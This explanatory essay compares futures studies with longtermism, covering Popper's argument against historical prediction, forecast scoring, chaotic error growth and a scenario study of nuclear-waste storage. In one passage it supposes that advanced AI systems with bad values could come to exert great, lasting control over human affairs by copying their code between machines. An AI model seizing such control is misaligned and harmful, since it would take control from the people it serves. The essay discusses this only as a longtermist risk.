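# Longtermist futures studies: whether the far future can be studied, and what follows for AI risk

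## The premises of futures studies and of longtermism

Futures studies is an academic field that formed after the Second World War. In *Futures Studies*, Inayatullah defines it as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the worldviews and myths underlying them. Longtermism is a more recent position in moral philosophy. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe it as roughly the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks of our time. They note that ordinary calls for long-term thinking concern decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists take seriously the effects of present actions thousands or even millions of years from now.

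Futurists, as people in futures studies call themselves, want to act today for the sake of people later, and so do longtermists. The two groups disagree about what anyone can know about the future. Most futurists hold that nobody can predict it, although our choices help to shape it. Longtermism requires that, for at least some acts, people today can tell whether the effects will be good or bad centuries or longer from now. If the futurists are right about prediction, it is not obvious that anyone can do this. The dispute matters in practice because longtermists count work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence among the acts whose good effects they think they can foresee.

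### What futurists assume

In the early years of futures studies, Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon worked at RAND, a think tank that served the US armed forces. They proposed a general theory of prediction that would let researchers treat social and political problems as confidently as problems in physics and chemistry, according to Anthoni, Van Leemput and colleagues (2020), in *Futures Studies*. By the late 1960s scholars in Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan had grown dissatisfied with this approach, and the field moved towards mapping several possible futures instead of forecasting one.

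Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in California, set out three premises in 1981. Voros (2001), in *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, restates them with some arguments of his own:

- The future is not predetermined.
- The future is not predictable.
- Our choices in the present can influence what happens.

Voros argues that the future is open because, according to quantum physics, the basic processes of nature are indeterminate, and whatever arises from them must be indeterminate too. He argues separately that the future would be unpredictable even if the universe were deterministic, because nobody can measure the present with infinite precision. Every model of the future therefore starts with small errors, which eventually make its predictions diverge from what happens.

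Neither argument settles much about society, because astronomers also work in an indeterminate universe with imprecise instruments, and they have published tables of solar eclipses up to the year 3000. Society differs from the solar system in that people change their behavior as they learn. The philosopher Karl Popper based his case against historical prediction on the growth of knowledge.

Wendell Bell, a sociologist at Yale, set out a longer list of assumptions in his *Foundations of Futures Studies*; Anthoni and colleagues count nine. They include that time runs in one direction and is irreversible, that human action requires thinking about the future, that the most useful knowledge is knowledge of the future, and that some futures are better than others. Bell also assumes that there are no facts about the future, because nobody can observe it. This seems to conflict with the assumption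 about useful knowledge.

Bell's solution was a theory of knowledge called critical realism. As Peter Bishop explains it in his review of the book in *Actuarial Futures* (1998), a person can have good reason to hold a belief without being able to prove it, and can have been justified in holding it even if it turns out to be false. The same is true of beliefs about the past and the present, so on this account claims about the future are in much the same position as other claims. Bell (2005), in *Creativity, Skepticism, and Visioning the Future*, still wants futurists to try seriously to falsify their assertions, by logic and by evidence, and to accept those that survive only provisionally.

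He also pointed out that possibilities and dispositions exist now, so researchers can study them empirically even though they cannot observe the future itself. Voros takes up this point in *On the philosophical foundations of futures research*. Everyone who will be over thirty in 2050 is already alive, so a demographer who wants to know how many there will be only has to estimate how many people will die before then. She cannot do the same for the year 3000, because none of the people she would need to count are alive today.

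James Dator, who founded a futures research centre at the University of Hawaii in 1969, is stricter. The main rule in his *What Futures Studies Is, and Is Not* is that nobody can predict "the future", because "the future" does not exist. He says researchers can forecast alternative futures and study the images of the future that people now hold and act upon. He thinks some guesses are better than others, but that nobody can precisely predict anything in society beyond the trivial, and that the future even professionals consider most likely is often among the least likely.

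This disagreement is partly about words. Bell wanted to keep the word "prediction", and meant by it any assertion about how the future might turn out, with its conditions and doubts attached. Most futurists reserve "prediction" for claims about what will happen and call the looser kind a forecast; Bishop expected Bell to lose that argument. But futurists also disagree about substance. The mainstream view in the field is that the future is unpredictable, and some who hold it make large exceptions. The Australian futurist Richard Slaughter agreed that nobody can know the future, but held that researchers can assign degrees of probability and forecast the consequences of a policy. The chapter *Some fundamental philosophical, psychological and intellectual assumptions of futures studies* includes the premise that the past can serve as a basis for predicting the future.

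### What longtermists assume

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) defends strong longtermism, a demanding version of the view. According to strong longtermism, the value of what we do depends mainly on consequences more than a century away. The argument has three premises, one moral, one about numbers and one about foresight.

The moral premise is that a joy or a pain matters equally whenever it occurs. If you could save either one person from torture ten years from now or two people a hundred years from now, with no other consequences, it seems clear that you should save the two. Economists discount future money because we expect to be richer later and an extra pound is worth less to a rich person, but a given amount of suffering does not matter less when people are richer.

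The premise about numbers is that the future may hold an enormous population. Greaves and colleagues estimate its size using expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of £300, for example, has an expected value of £3. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that outcome contains 10<sup>17</sup> people, and a thousandth of that is 100 trillion. They regard this figure as cautious because it leaves out any settlement of space, but it comes entirely from an outcome to which they give a 0.1% chance.

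Greaves and colleagues also consider the objection that we should concentrate on the near future because the world is too complex for anyone to foresee what an act will do decades from now, let alone centuries. They accept that this is true of many acts, but not of all. They compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. The ball keeps moving while it is on the grass, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. Human extinction is like the hole because it is a persistent state, and so, to a lesser degree, is human survival. Someone who makes extinction less likely therefore does not need to predict the detailed course of events.

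An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Some moral views attach little value to bringing new people into existence, and on those views extinction may not be so bad. Greaves and colleagues reply that people who hold these views should still care about other persistent states. For example, advanced AI systems might come to exert great control over human affairs, and they might last indefinitely because their code can be copied from machine to machine. Whether they had the right values would then matter for a very long time.

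Their worked example uses Matheny's 2007 estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With an expected future population of 100 trillion, the system would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If we instead count only the next ten centuries, with ten billion births in each, and assume that humanity would otherwise survive them, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $400,000 each. Both calculations use the same asteroid risk and moral premise, so the thousandfold difference comes from how much of the future is counted.

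### Four things that "studying the future" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether the far future can be studied is between people who have different activities in mind. Inayatullah writes that futures studies looks five to fifty years ahead, and occasionally as far as 1,000, while ordinary planning looks one to five years ahead. Studying the world's population in the year 3000 would mean looking 974 years ahead, which is at the outer edge of what futurists attempt but early by the standards of longtermist writing.

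The most ambitious way to study the far future would be to predict specific events, such as that 11 billion people will be alive on 1 January 3000. Futurists reject this kind of prediction, and longtermists don't need it either. Greaves and colleagues suppose ten billion people in each century because they need a figure for a calculation, and they acknowledge that the range of possibilities is wide.

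A more modest aim is to set bounds. The world's population cannot fall below zero or rise without limit. If it grew by 1% a year from today's 8 billion or so, it would reach about 130 trillion by 3000, or nearly one person for every square metre of land on Earth. Average growth will therefore be lower than that, unless very large numbers of people live elsewhere. We can know this about the year 3000 without having any idea what the actual population will be.

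Futurists would more naturally map alternatives. In one, humanity is extinct by 3000; in another, centuries of low birth rates have left a few hundred million people; in a third, the population has stayed around ten billion; in a fourth, most people live off the Earth. A scenario is an internally consistent account of a future, and its writer does not claim that it will happen. Voros's primer sorts futures into classes. A possible future may need knowledge that nobody has yet, a plausible one fits what we know now, and a probable one continues current trends at least in part. A preferable future is one that somebody wants, and it can fall in any of the other classes. Inayatullah would also ask how different civilisations think about population, and why experts treat it as a problem of poor countries' numbers and not also of rich countries' consumption. These methods do not produce probabilities,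 and most futurists do not intend them to.

Finally, one can estimate the effect of an act, such as whether a deflection system built in the 2030s would lower the chance that the population in 3000 is zero. This means comparing two courses of action, which is sometimes possible without knowing the outcome. Someone who loads a die cannot predict the next throw, but he knows which face he has made more likely. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, frame much of their subject this way. They define the far future as starting roughly 100 years from now, and ask whether AI raises or lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, premature extinction, the "locking in" of some important feature of the world for an extremely long time, or another lasting change in how good the world is, such as the end of all disease.

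Longtermists need this kind of study but do not need to predict events. Such study still commits them to claims about probabilities, and it is reasonable to ask how anyone could tell whether those claims are accurate.

### How to tell a good probability from a bad one

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date when someone can check it. Over short horizons, researchers can measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen.

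A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. Suppose the question is whether the world's population will pass 8.5 billion by the end of 2030. One forecaster says 90% and another says 60%:

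| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The bold forecaster gains a little when she is right and loses a lot when she is wrong. The rule also rewards honesty. If she believes the chance is 70% and says so, she should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

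A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Her 30% is a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a class of comparable cases. Most careful forecasters start from base rates, but there are few to use for the far future. Some fifty centuries of written history contain no human extinction, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to record an extinction if one had happened. One could instead compare humanity with other mammal species, or ask how often past civilisations collapsed, but the answer would depend largely on the class chosen.

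Nobody alive today will score a forecast about the year 3000. Bell demands that futurists try to falsify their claims, but at this range they can only partly do so. They can still check claims with logic, as in the 1% growth calculation. They can also use evidence to test the theory behind a forecast or the forecaster's record over shorter horizons, but someone then has to argue that the theory or the record carries over to a date centuries away.

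### Where the premises agree and where they collide

Many of the premises on the two lists are compatible. Longtermists need an open future as much as Amara did, since no one could improve a predetermined one. Bell's assumption that some futures are better than others is consistent with the moral premise, and nothing in Amara or Dator contradicts giving equal weight to people who live later. A futurist can also accept a vast future population as one plausible alternative, but a follower of Dator would object to the 0.1% probability that Greaves and colleagues assign to it. Slaughter, who thought degrees of probability were legitimate, would have less reason to object in principle, though he might well ask where that figure came from.

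In the quiz that accompanies his review, Bishop says that people have more influence over the long term than over the short, because most short-term outcomes are already settled while steady effort adds up. He may well be right, but if influence grows with distance while foresight shrinks, our acts will have large effects on the year 3000 and we will have little idea whether those effects are good. Philosophers call this cluelessness, meaning that we have no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Amara's premises describe this condition quite well and offer no way out of it. A futurist with a twenty-year horizon can live with it, because he expects to look again in five years and correct his course. Dator likewise describes preferred futures as visions that people keep revising, and warns against treating any of them as a final solution.

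Openness causes a second difficulty, which gets less attention. If people can shape their future by their choices, so can everyone who comes after them. Suppose a government today adopts a policy that raises the birth rate. Thirty or forty generations separate us from the year 3000, and any of them may reverse the policy, offset it, or invent something that makes it irrelevant. Longtermists therefore have to find states that later people cannot undo or will not want to. Extinction is the clearest example because it leaves nobody to undo it. Other proposed examples, such as rule by AI systems with bad values, depend on an argument that they would last.

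So the two sets of premises do not directly contradict each other. Someone can deny that anybody can predict the year 3000 and still hold that a particular act makes humanity less likely to be extinct by then. The longtermist must also claim persistence, meaning that the difference an act makes continues over time, and Amara, Bell and Dator make no such claim. The difference need not be certain to last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built models to test whether even a small and fading chance of persistence would be enough for the longtermist's argument.

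## The view that human history cannot be predicted

Most futurists take it as a premise that nobody can predict what society will become. Karl Popper thought he had proved it. He outlined the proof in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and critics of longtermism still rely on it. The computer scientist Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes it at length. It has five steps:

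1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can yield predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore "historicism" has the wrong aim.

Popper used "historicism" to mean any approach that makes historical prediction the main aim of social science and hopes to achieve it by finding the laws or trends behind history. His main target was Marxism, which he had once believed. He later called it a trap to reason that, because socialism was scientifically certain to arrive, anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the deaths that resistance would cause.

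*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but his prediction failed because later generations learned things he could not have known about growing food and limiting births.

Popper thought his argument still allowed some social predictions, such as economists' predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument applies to a historical development only to the extent that new knowledge can influence it, so it is stronger against some claims about the future than others.

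### Why nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

The claim that nobody can predict new knowledge is the step that needs the most support. Popper found it convincing in itself, because we cannot know today what we will only find out tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with a story, which Masrani retells. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, so the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. Predicting a radically new concept requires stating it, so its invention is no longer in the future.

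Popper's argument works for new ideas, but much new knowledge does not consist of new ideas. In 1990 a biologist could predict, without knowing the sequence, that her colleagues would one day read the whole human genome. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, takes a more moderate position than Popper. He argues that a substantial part of future knowledge is inscrutable to us now, with facts about the past as the main exception.

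Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a sharper objection. If "future knowledge" means things that people do not know now but will know later, then by definition nobody knows them now, but the definition does not show that there will be any such things. Similarly, a professor who tells his students that they can't know the exam answers they don't know has not shown that there are any such answers. The objection is correct, but it weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to. The same article accepts that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and that we should bet on this continuing. Popper's premise then rests on experience rather than logic. This is a problem for Popper, who rejected inference from past cases to future ones, but not for people who accept such inference.

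He also published a formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), crediting Alan Turing with the technique. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his statement that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A computer predicting what it will have worked out an hour from now must represent its present state and then go through everything it will do during that hour, including its work on the prediction. It cannot finish this in less than an hour, so the prediction comes too late. A predictor outside the system would avoid this problem, but a society that wants to predict its own science has no outside predictor.

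The physicist David Wolpert has since proved a more general theorem, which, according to Scientific American, covers any inference device inside the universe it is trying to predict, whatever its computing power. The proof uses a version of the liar's paradox. If a supposedly perfect predictor is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", it will be wrong whether it answers yes or no. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) examines a related puzzle and concludes that it shows only that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to falsify it. Results of this kind rule out a predictor that is right about everything, but they do not establish whether the questions a predictor must get wrong include any that a historian or demographer cares about.

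The everyday argument is therefore more useful than the formal ones. People will probably discover important things that nobody can now describe, and some of those discoveries will change history.

### Prediction, prophecy and probability

Popper distinguished a conditional prediction, "if X happens, Y will happen", from an unconditional prophecy, "Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists mostly make conditional predictions. An astronomer can prophesy an eclipse because she combines physical laws with knowledge that the conditions hold. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one, but Popper thought modern society surely was not.

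The physicist David Deutsch uses similar terms differently from Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can yet know. Deutsch would count a table of eclipses as prediction, although Popper would call it a legitimate sort of prophecy. Deutsch also applies the distinction to probabilities. In his view, the fate of civilisation depends on knowledge that people have not yet created, so we cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is.

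Masrani applies this criticism to longtermism using Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can use them to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 and that two moons of Uranus, Desdemona and Cressida, will collide in about a million years. Trends depend on conditions and stop when those conditions change. For example, a child's rapid growth in her first two years does not continue until she is fifty. In his view, longtermists mistake a trend in technological progress for a law when they assume that GPT-3 had to be a step closer to superintelligence than GPT-2.

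Language models have kept improving since GPT-3, but this does not refute him, because he says that trends can stop, not that this one would stop soon. However, the people he criticises mostly do not claim certainty. They say that progress might well continue, and that the chance is high enough to act on. He anticipates this reply and dismisses it, because he thinks expected values let longtermists keep prophesying while denying it.

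Ben Chugg, who developed the critique alongside him, questions where the probabilities come from. An early version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, supposes that $1 billion of grants could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. If a quadrillion people are still to come, that would save ten billion lives in expectation, or 100,000 for every $10,000 donated. Chugg objects that nobody derived the 0.001% from data. One person could put the reduction at 5% and another at 10<sup>-19</sup>%, and he sees no way to decide between them. If a sceptic insists on a tiny probability, a longtermist can restore the conclusion by assuming a larger future population. Estimates of how many lives a bed net saves draw on trials, and Chugg thinks it is misleading to compare them with the AI estimate as though both measured something in the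 world.

He is right that the multiplication adds no evidence. If the 0.001% is a guess, so are the 100,000 lives. But a probability can still be useful without frequency data. Engineers estimate the chance that a new rocket will fail on its first flight by reasoning from its components and from the first flights of other rockets. Their figure expresses a belief, which can be better or worse informed. Refusing to give a figure still involves a judgement, because a government that spends nothing on a risk acts as if spending would achieve little.

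Chugg proposes instead that we work on the problems we can see and correct our mistakes as they appear. This is close to what Popper called piecemeal social engineering, in which a government pursues one limited aim at a time and adjusts when it finds unwanted effects. It is good advice for most of what governments do, but much weaker for human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

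The objection also applies more strongly to some parts of a calculation than to others. In the asteroid example of Greaves and colleagues, astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate the chance of an impact, but no comparable data support the 0.1% chance that humanity will last a billion years.

### Errors that double

Popper's argument would hold even if we could measure the present perfectly. Voros's point, that small errors in measurement eventually ruin a forecast, is a separate one, and it is easier to judge with numbers. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. If it starts at *e* and doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it is *e* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it stays useful for

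*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) years.

Suppose we know the present to one part in a million and can tolerate an error of one part in ten. The error can then grow 100,000-fold, which takes 16.6 doublings. If it doubles every five years, the forecast lasts 83 years. Measuring the present 1,000 times more precisely would allow only about ten more doublings, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, and the forecast would last 133 years. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 50 years.

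| Time for an error to double | Extra horizon from measuring 1,000 times better | Growth of today's error by the year 3000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | about 50 years | 4 × 10<sup>58</sup> times |
| 25 years | about 250 years | about 500 billion times |
| 100 years | about 1,000 years | about 850 times |

If errors in forecasting human history double every five years, no conceivable measurement would be precise enough to forecast the year 3000, but if they double every century, such a forecast might be possible. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double, so astronomers can publish eclipse tables.

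A society would behave like this only if three things were true. Fairly stable rules would have to connect one state of society to the next, or there would be no model in which an error could double. Small differences would have to spread rather than cancel out. And those differences would have to affect the quantity we want to forecast. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near an assassin. A different route might have saved the archduke's life, but historians dispute whether it would have prevented a European war. Such accidents hardly affect the number of people over eighty in 2050, because millions of separate accidents average out.

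A society's doubling time is very hard to measure because nobody can run the society twice from slightly different starting points. Masrani quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who blames the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems" for the failure of geopolitical forecasts ten years out. Those dynamics may explain the failures, but other explanations also fit, including the growth of knowledge. Simon Lohse, a philosopher of social science, examined three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle and concluded that none succeeds when judged against what social scientists actually do.

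Some questions can be answered even about clearly chaotic systems. The essay *Revisiting Popper* gives the example of debris around a distant star, whose development physicists cannot predict even though they know which forces act on it. A reader replied that physicists can simulate such systems without solving the equations, as climate modellers do. Simulations can reveal what usually happens, such as how often planets form, even when they cannot show where a particular rock will end up. Similarly, weather forecasts become much less useful after a couple of weeks, but we can still predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January.

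### Why the Sun and the climate are not enough

Some predictions reach much further than two weeks. Astronomers expect the Sun to exhaust the hydrogen in its core in about five billion years, and climatologists can predict much about how today's carbon dioxide will affect the climate in 2100. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used both sciences to answer Popper's modern followers, in comments summarised by Masrani. Daniel accepts that forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder than forecasting the climate, but sees only a difference of degree. He adds that economic development is also unpredictable in Popper's sense, yet nobody concludes that we should do nothing about it. Anders Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also argued that the Popperian critique goes too far, and considered how to study long-range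 futures in a way that evidence could refute.

Masrani replies that climatologists have physical laws, such as those governing the greenhouse effect, and asks what corresponding laws longtermists have. The question is fair, although he treats climate inconsistently. In the main text he counts climate science's predictions as a success, but in an appendix that follows the statistician Nate Silver he dismisses forecasts eighty or a hundred years ahead as basically meaningless.

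Climate projections combine claims about physics with claims about what people will do. Physics links the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to the amount of warming, but emissions depend on policies and on inventions such as cheap solar panels. Climatologists therefore publish separate projections for several levels of emissions. These are conditional predictions, which Popper allowed. So Daniel's comparison supports claims of the form "if people do this, that will follow", provided a well-tested theory connects the two, but it does not support forecasts of what people will choose to do. For AI, the theory would have to explain how advanced systems behave when developers train them in a given way.

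Deutsch argued in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that nobody can predict even the Sun's colour ten billion years from now without taking a view on the future of life on Earth, since our descendants might learn to control the Sun and might want to. The astronomers' forecast therefore assumes that nobody will interfere. The sceptics' best answer to the examples from physics is that wherever people can act on what they learn, physical laws constrain the outcome without determining it.

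Unlike planets, societies also respond to predictions about themselves. McDonough points out that capitalists could read in Marx's own books about the weaknesses that were supposed to destroy them, which gave them a reason to fix those weaknesses.

### Outlines and boundaries

At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. A planner may need only this kind of outline of a future discovery, without the details. But a vaguer forecast is less likely to be useful, even though it is more likely to be right. For example, the forecast that people in 3000 will have better medicine is fairly safe but doesn't help anyone choose a policy.

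In *Flogging a Straw Man*, Taylor accepts that Popper's argument rules out knowing the exact future states of a society, but he thinks it still allows for broad patterns of development, like the stages in an organism's life. This comparison is generous, because biologists have watched countless frogs grow from tadpoles, while there is only one world history to observe.

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Rozov's *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper* (1997) contains a more developed defence. Rozov looks for "middle-range" laws, which hold for a particular kind of society or period, rather than a law of all history. He thinks stable combinations of these laws can explain long-term patterns. His main example is the work of the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained the long cycles in which Chinese, European and Russian powers expanded and contracted as the repeated effect of a few simple laws.

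Rozov says that Popper's point about the growth of knowledge is obvious. New religions, ideologies and legal ideas also change history, and scientists can't predict those either. But he argues that, outside isolated systems such as the solar system, even natural scientists can usually predict only the boundaries within which events will fall, and historians can aim for the same. He calls the range of conditions under which a trend continues its "framework of feasibility". A forecaster should state this range and judge beforehand whether new discoveries could push society outside it. If they could, she should make her forecast less precise by widening its boundaries.

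He gives the example of air pollution in Tokyo, which grew alarmingly fast until the city raised its fines on polluters every year and invested in cleaner technology, after which the air became acceptable. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been wrong, but stating the conditions it depended on, including weak penalties, would have shown what to watch.

The weak point is the judgement that no future discovery will break a trend, which requires knowledge about inventions that nobody has made. Physical limits sometimes supply that knowledge, for example by ruling out perpetual motion machines, but social regularities rarely do. Collins's laws describe states that hold territory with armies, and may be of little use for predicting a world in which machines do most of the fighting. Rozov's method is persuasive over decades, but a forecast over a thousand years might need boundaries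 so wide that almost anything would fit inside them.

### Which claims about the far future survive

Popper's argument depends on people continuing to learn. Human learning would stop if humanity died out, so the permanence of extinction is one of the few claims about the far future that his argument gives us no reason to doubt. This supports only part of the golf-hole argument of Greaves and colleagues, which also depends on the probability of extinction and the value of avoiding it. Popper's argument applies to both. New knowledge can make extinction more likely, as the invention of nuclear weapons may have done, or less likely, as asteroid deflection would. It will also determine what humanity does if it survives.

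He does establish that, if important discoveries lie ahead, nobody can write the history of the next thousand years in advance. Many useful claims about the future are much weaker than that. The upper bound on the world's population in 3000 holds whatever people invent, so long as they stay on Earth. Conditional claims can be equally secure. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the one before, with thirty years between generations, today's 8 billion people would have about 700,000 descendants alive in 3000. No discovery can change that arithmetic, but one could easily make the condition false, since it requires people to go on behaving in the same way for more than thirty generations.

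Broad trends are somewhat predictable. Falling birth rates are evidence about the coming decades, and demographers who understand why people have fewer children can say what would have to change for the fall to stop. The further ahead they look, the more their forecast depends on having a complete list of possible changes, and Popper gives good reason to think the list will never be complete.

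## The view that futures can be explored but not predicted

Most futurists want to know what could happen, which they regard as a different question from what will happen. Veli Virmajoki, a philosopher at the Finland Futures Research Centre in Turku, has asked what futurists are experts in, since economists already study economies and demographers study populations. Virmajoki (2026), in *The Greatest Mystery of Futures Studies*, proposes that their subject is the "possibility space", roughly the range of futures open from the present. This space covers many domains, people disagree about the present it starts from, and it changes when people act on descriptions of it.

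A study of possibilities can succeed even if none of them happens. A hospital that plans for a flood has not wasted its time if the river stays low. Virmajoki argues in *The shining* that researchers justify a method relative to a goal, so failing to produce a precise forecast doesn't count against a method meant to provoke reflection. A researcher who builds stories about the future from interviews must still explain how the interviews bear on the future and whether the stories are robust enough for the people who will use them.

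Some futurists still make predictions. In his overview for BBVA OpenMind, Inayatullah describes four approaches to studying the future, of which only the predictive one can be judged by whether its forecasts come true. Interpretive researchers compare the images of the future that different cultures hold, critical researchers ask who benefits from a given future, and in participatory work the people affected develop futures for themselves.

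### A scenario study worked through

One common method is morphological analysis. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey 2022) describes how analysts break a problem into variables, list the values each could take, and work out which combinations of values are possible. Futurists often call the variables drivers.

Suppose a government must decide what to do with its spent nuclear fuel and wants to think 300 years ahead. It can keep the fuel in a guarded store on the surface or seal it in a repository 500 metres underground. Its planners choose three drivers:

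| Driver | Possible values in 300 years |
| --- | --- |
| Government | one unbroken state; states that come and go; nothing larger than a town |
| Science | ahead of today's; like today's; mostly lost |
| Deep drilling | common; rare; none |

Taking one value from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, but seven drivers with six values each give 279,936. Ritchey (2015) explains in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that larger problems are manageable because analysts check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. If a pair cannot coexist, they delete every combination that contains it. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values, *v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × … × *v*<sub>N</sub>, while the number of pairs is the sum of *v*<sub>i</sub> × *v*<sub>j</sub> over every pair of drivers. The fuel problem has 9 +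 9 + 9 = 27 pairs, as many as it has combinations, but the seven-driver problem has only 21 × 36 = 756.

Two values can conflict logically. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building them "only in the largest cities" contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. A pair can also conflict with experience. In a Japanese study of disasters, "earthquake" was incompatible with "prevent the hazard" because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Ritchey also allows analysts to exclude a pair because they find it unacceptable, but wants them to label such exclusions clearly, since an unacceptable future may still occur.

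The planners delete four pairs, all because of experience:

- Nothing larger than a town, with science ahead of today's. Research needs big institutions.
- One unbroken state, with science mostly lost. Its agencies would have preserved the knowledge.
- Nothing larger than a town, with common deep drilling. Nobody could pay for it.
- Science mostly lost, with common deep drilling. Drillers need engineers.

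Each deletion removes three combinations, but three combinations contain two deleted pairs, so the deletions remove nine in total and leave 18. Ritchey says a typical model shrinks by 90% or even 99%, but one this small shrinks less.

The last deletion is a mistake. In 1835, brine drillers at Zigong, in Sichuan, reached a depth of 1,001 metres with bamboo cables and iron bits, about sixty years before anyone discovered radioactivity. Restoring the pair brings back one combination, for a total of 19. This combination is a bad one for a repository because people could drill down to the fuel without knowing what radiation is.

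Nobody wants to read 19 scenarios, so the planners write up a few that differ widely. Each needs a story of how the world got there. In one, two centuries of wars destroy the archives, a new kingdom taxes salt heavily, and merchants start drilling for brine wherever the rock looks promising. The planners then test both options against each story:

| Scenario | Guarded surface store | Sealed deep repository |
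| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbroken state, science like today's, rare drilling | Safe while taxpayers pay for guards | Safe |
| Changing states, better science, common drilling | Unguarded between governments | Drillers may hit it, but would notice the radiation |
| Changing states, lost science, common drilling | People break open the casks for metal | Drillers may hit it without knowing what it is |
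| Nothing larger than a town, lost science, no drilling | People break open the casks for metal | Safe, because nobody can reach it |

The repository does at least as well as the surface store in every row, and the planners have also learned to avoid sites with salt, oil or ore worth drilling for, all without assigning any probabilities. But if the surface store had done better in one row, the planners would have needed to decide how much that row mattered, either by giving it a probability or by adopting some other rule, such as those of robust decision making.

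Ritchey used the method in much this way for Sweden's rescue services. His model had 768 combinations of staff, equipment and other resources for responding to hazardous-materials accidents. Analysts linked it to accident scenarios to find out which improvements would help most.

### Judging scenarios before the date arrives

The planners cannot wait 300 years to find out whether their study was any good. They can check its consistency now, but the drillers of Zigong show that such a check is only as good as the checkers' knowledge. The check can also leave in futures that are impossible. A town that can afford any two of a school, a bridge and a hospital may be unable to afford all three, and an analyst who looks only at pairs will miss this. Ritchey worries more about deleting too many futures. If two drivers affect each other only through a third, an analyst who also imposes a direct conflict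 between them counts the constraint twice and may delete futures that could happen.

Breadth is a second thing to look for. A crude test is whether each value of each driver appears in at least one written scenario, as it does in the table above. Many well-funded studies would do badly on a stricter test. In *Excluded futures*, Paul Raskin and Rob Swart (2020) found that global scenario assessments tend to stay close to futures that develop gradually from current trends, which they called "continuity bias".

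Readers should also be able to trace each claim to an assumption they can dispute. *What can we know about the future?* (2021) recommends the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument for this purpose. In this model, a claim comes with its evidence, the principle connecting the two, a statement of how strong the claim is, and the conditions under which it would fail. For the claim "People without modern science could drill into the repository", the evidence would be the Zigong well, and the principle would be that what people did once they could do again. The claim would be qualified with "possibly", and it would fail if the rock were harder than Sichuan's. A geologist could then dispute the assumption about the rock without rejecting the whole scenario.

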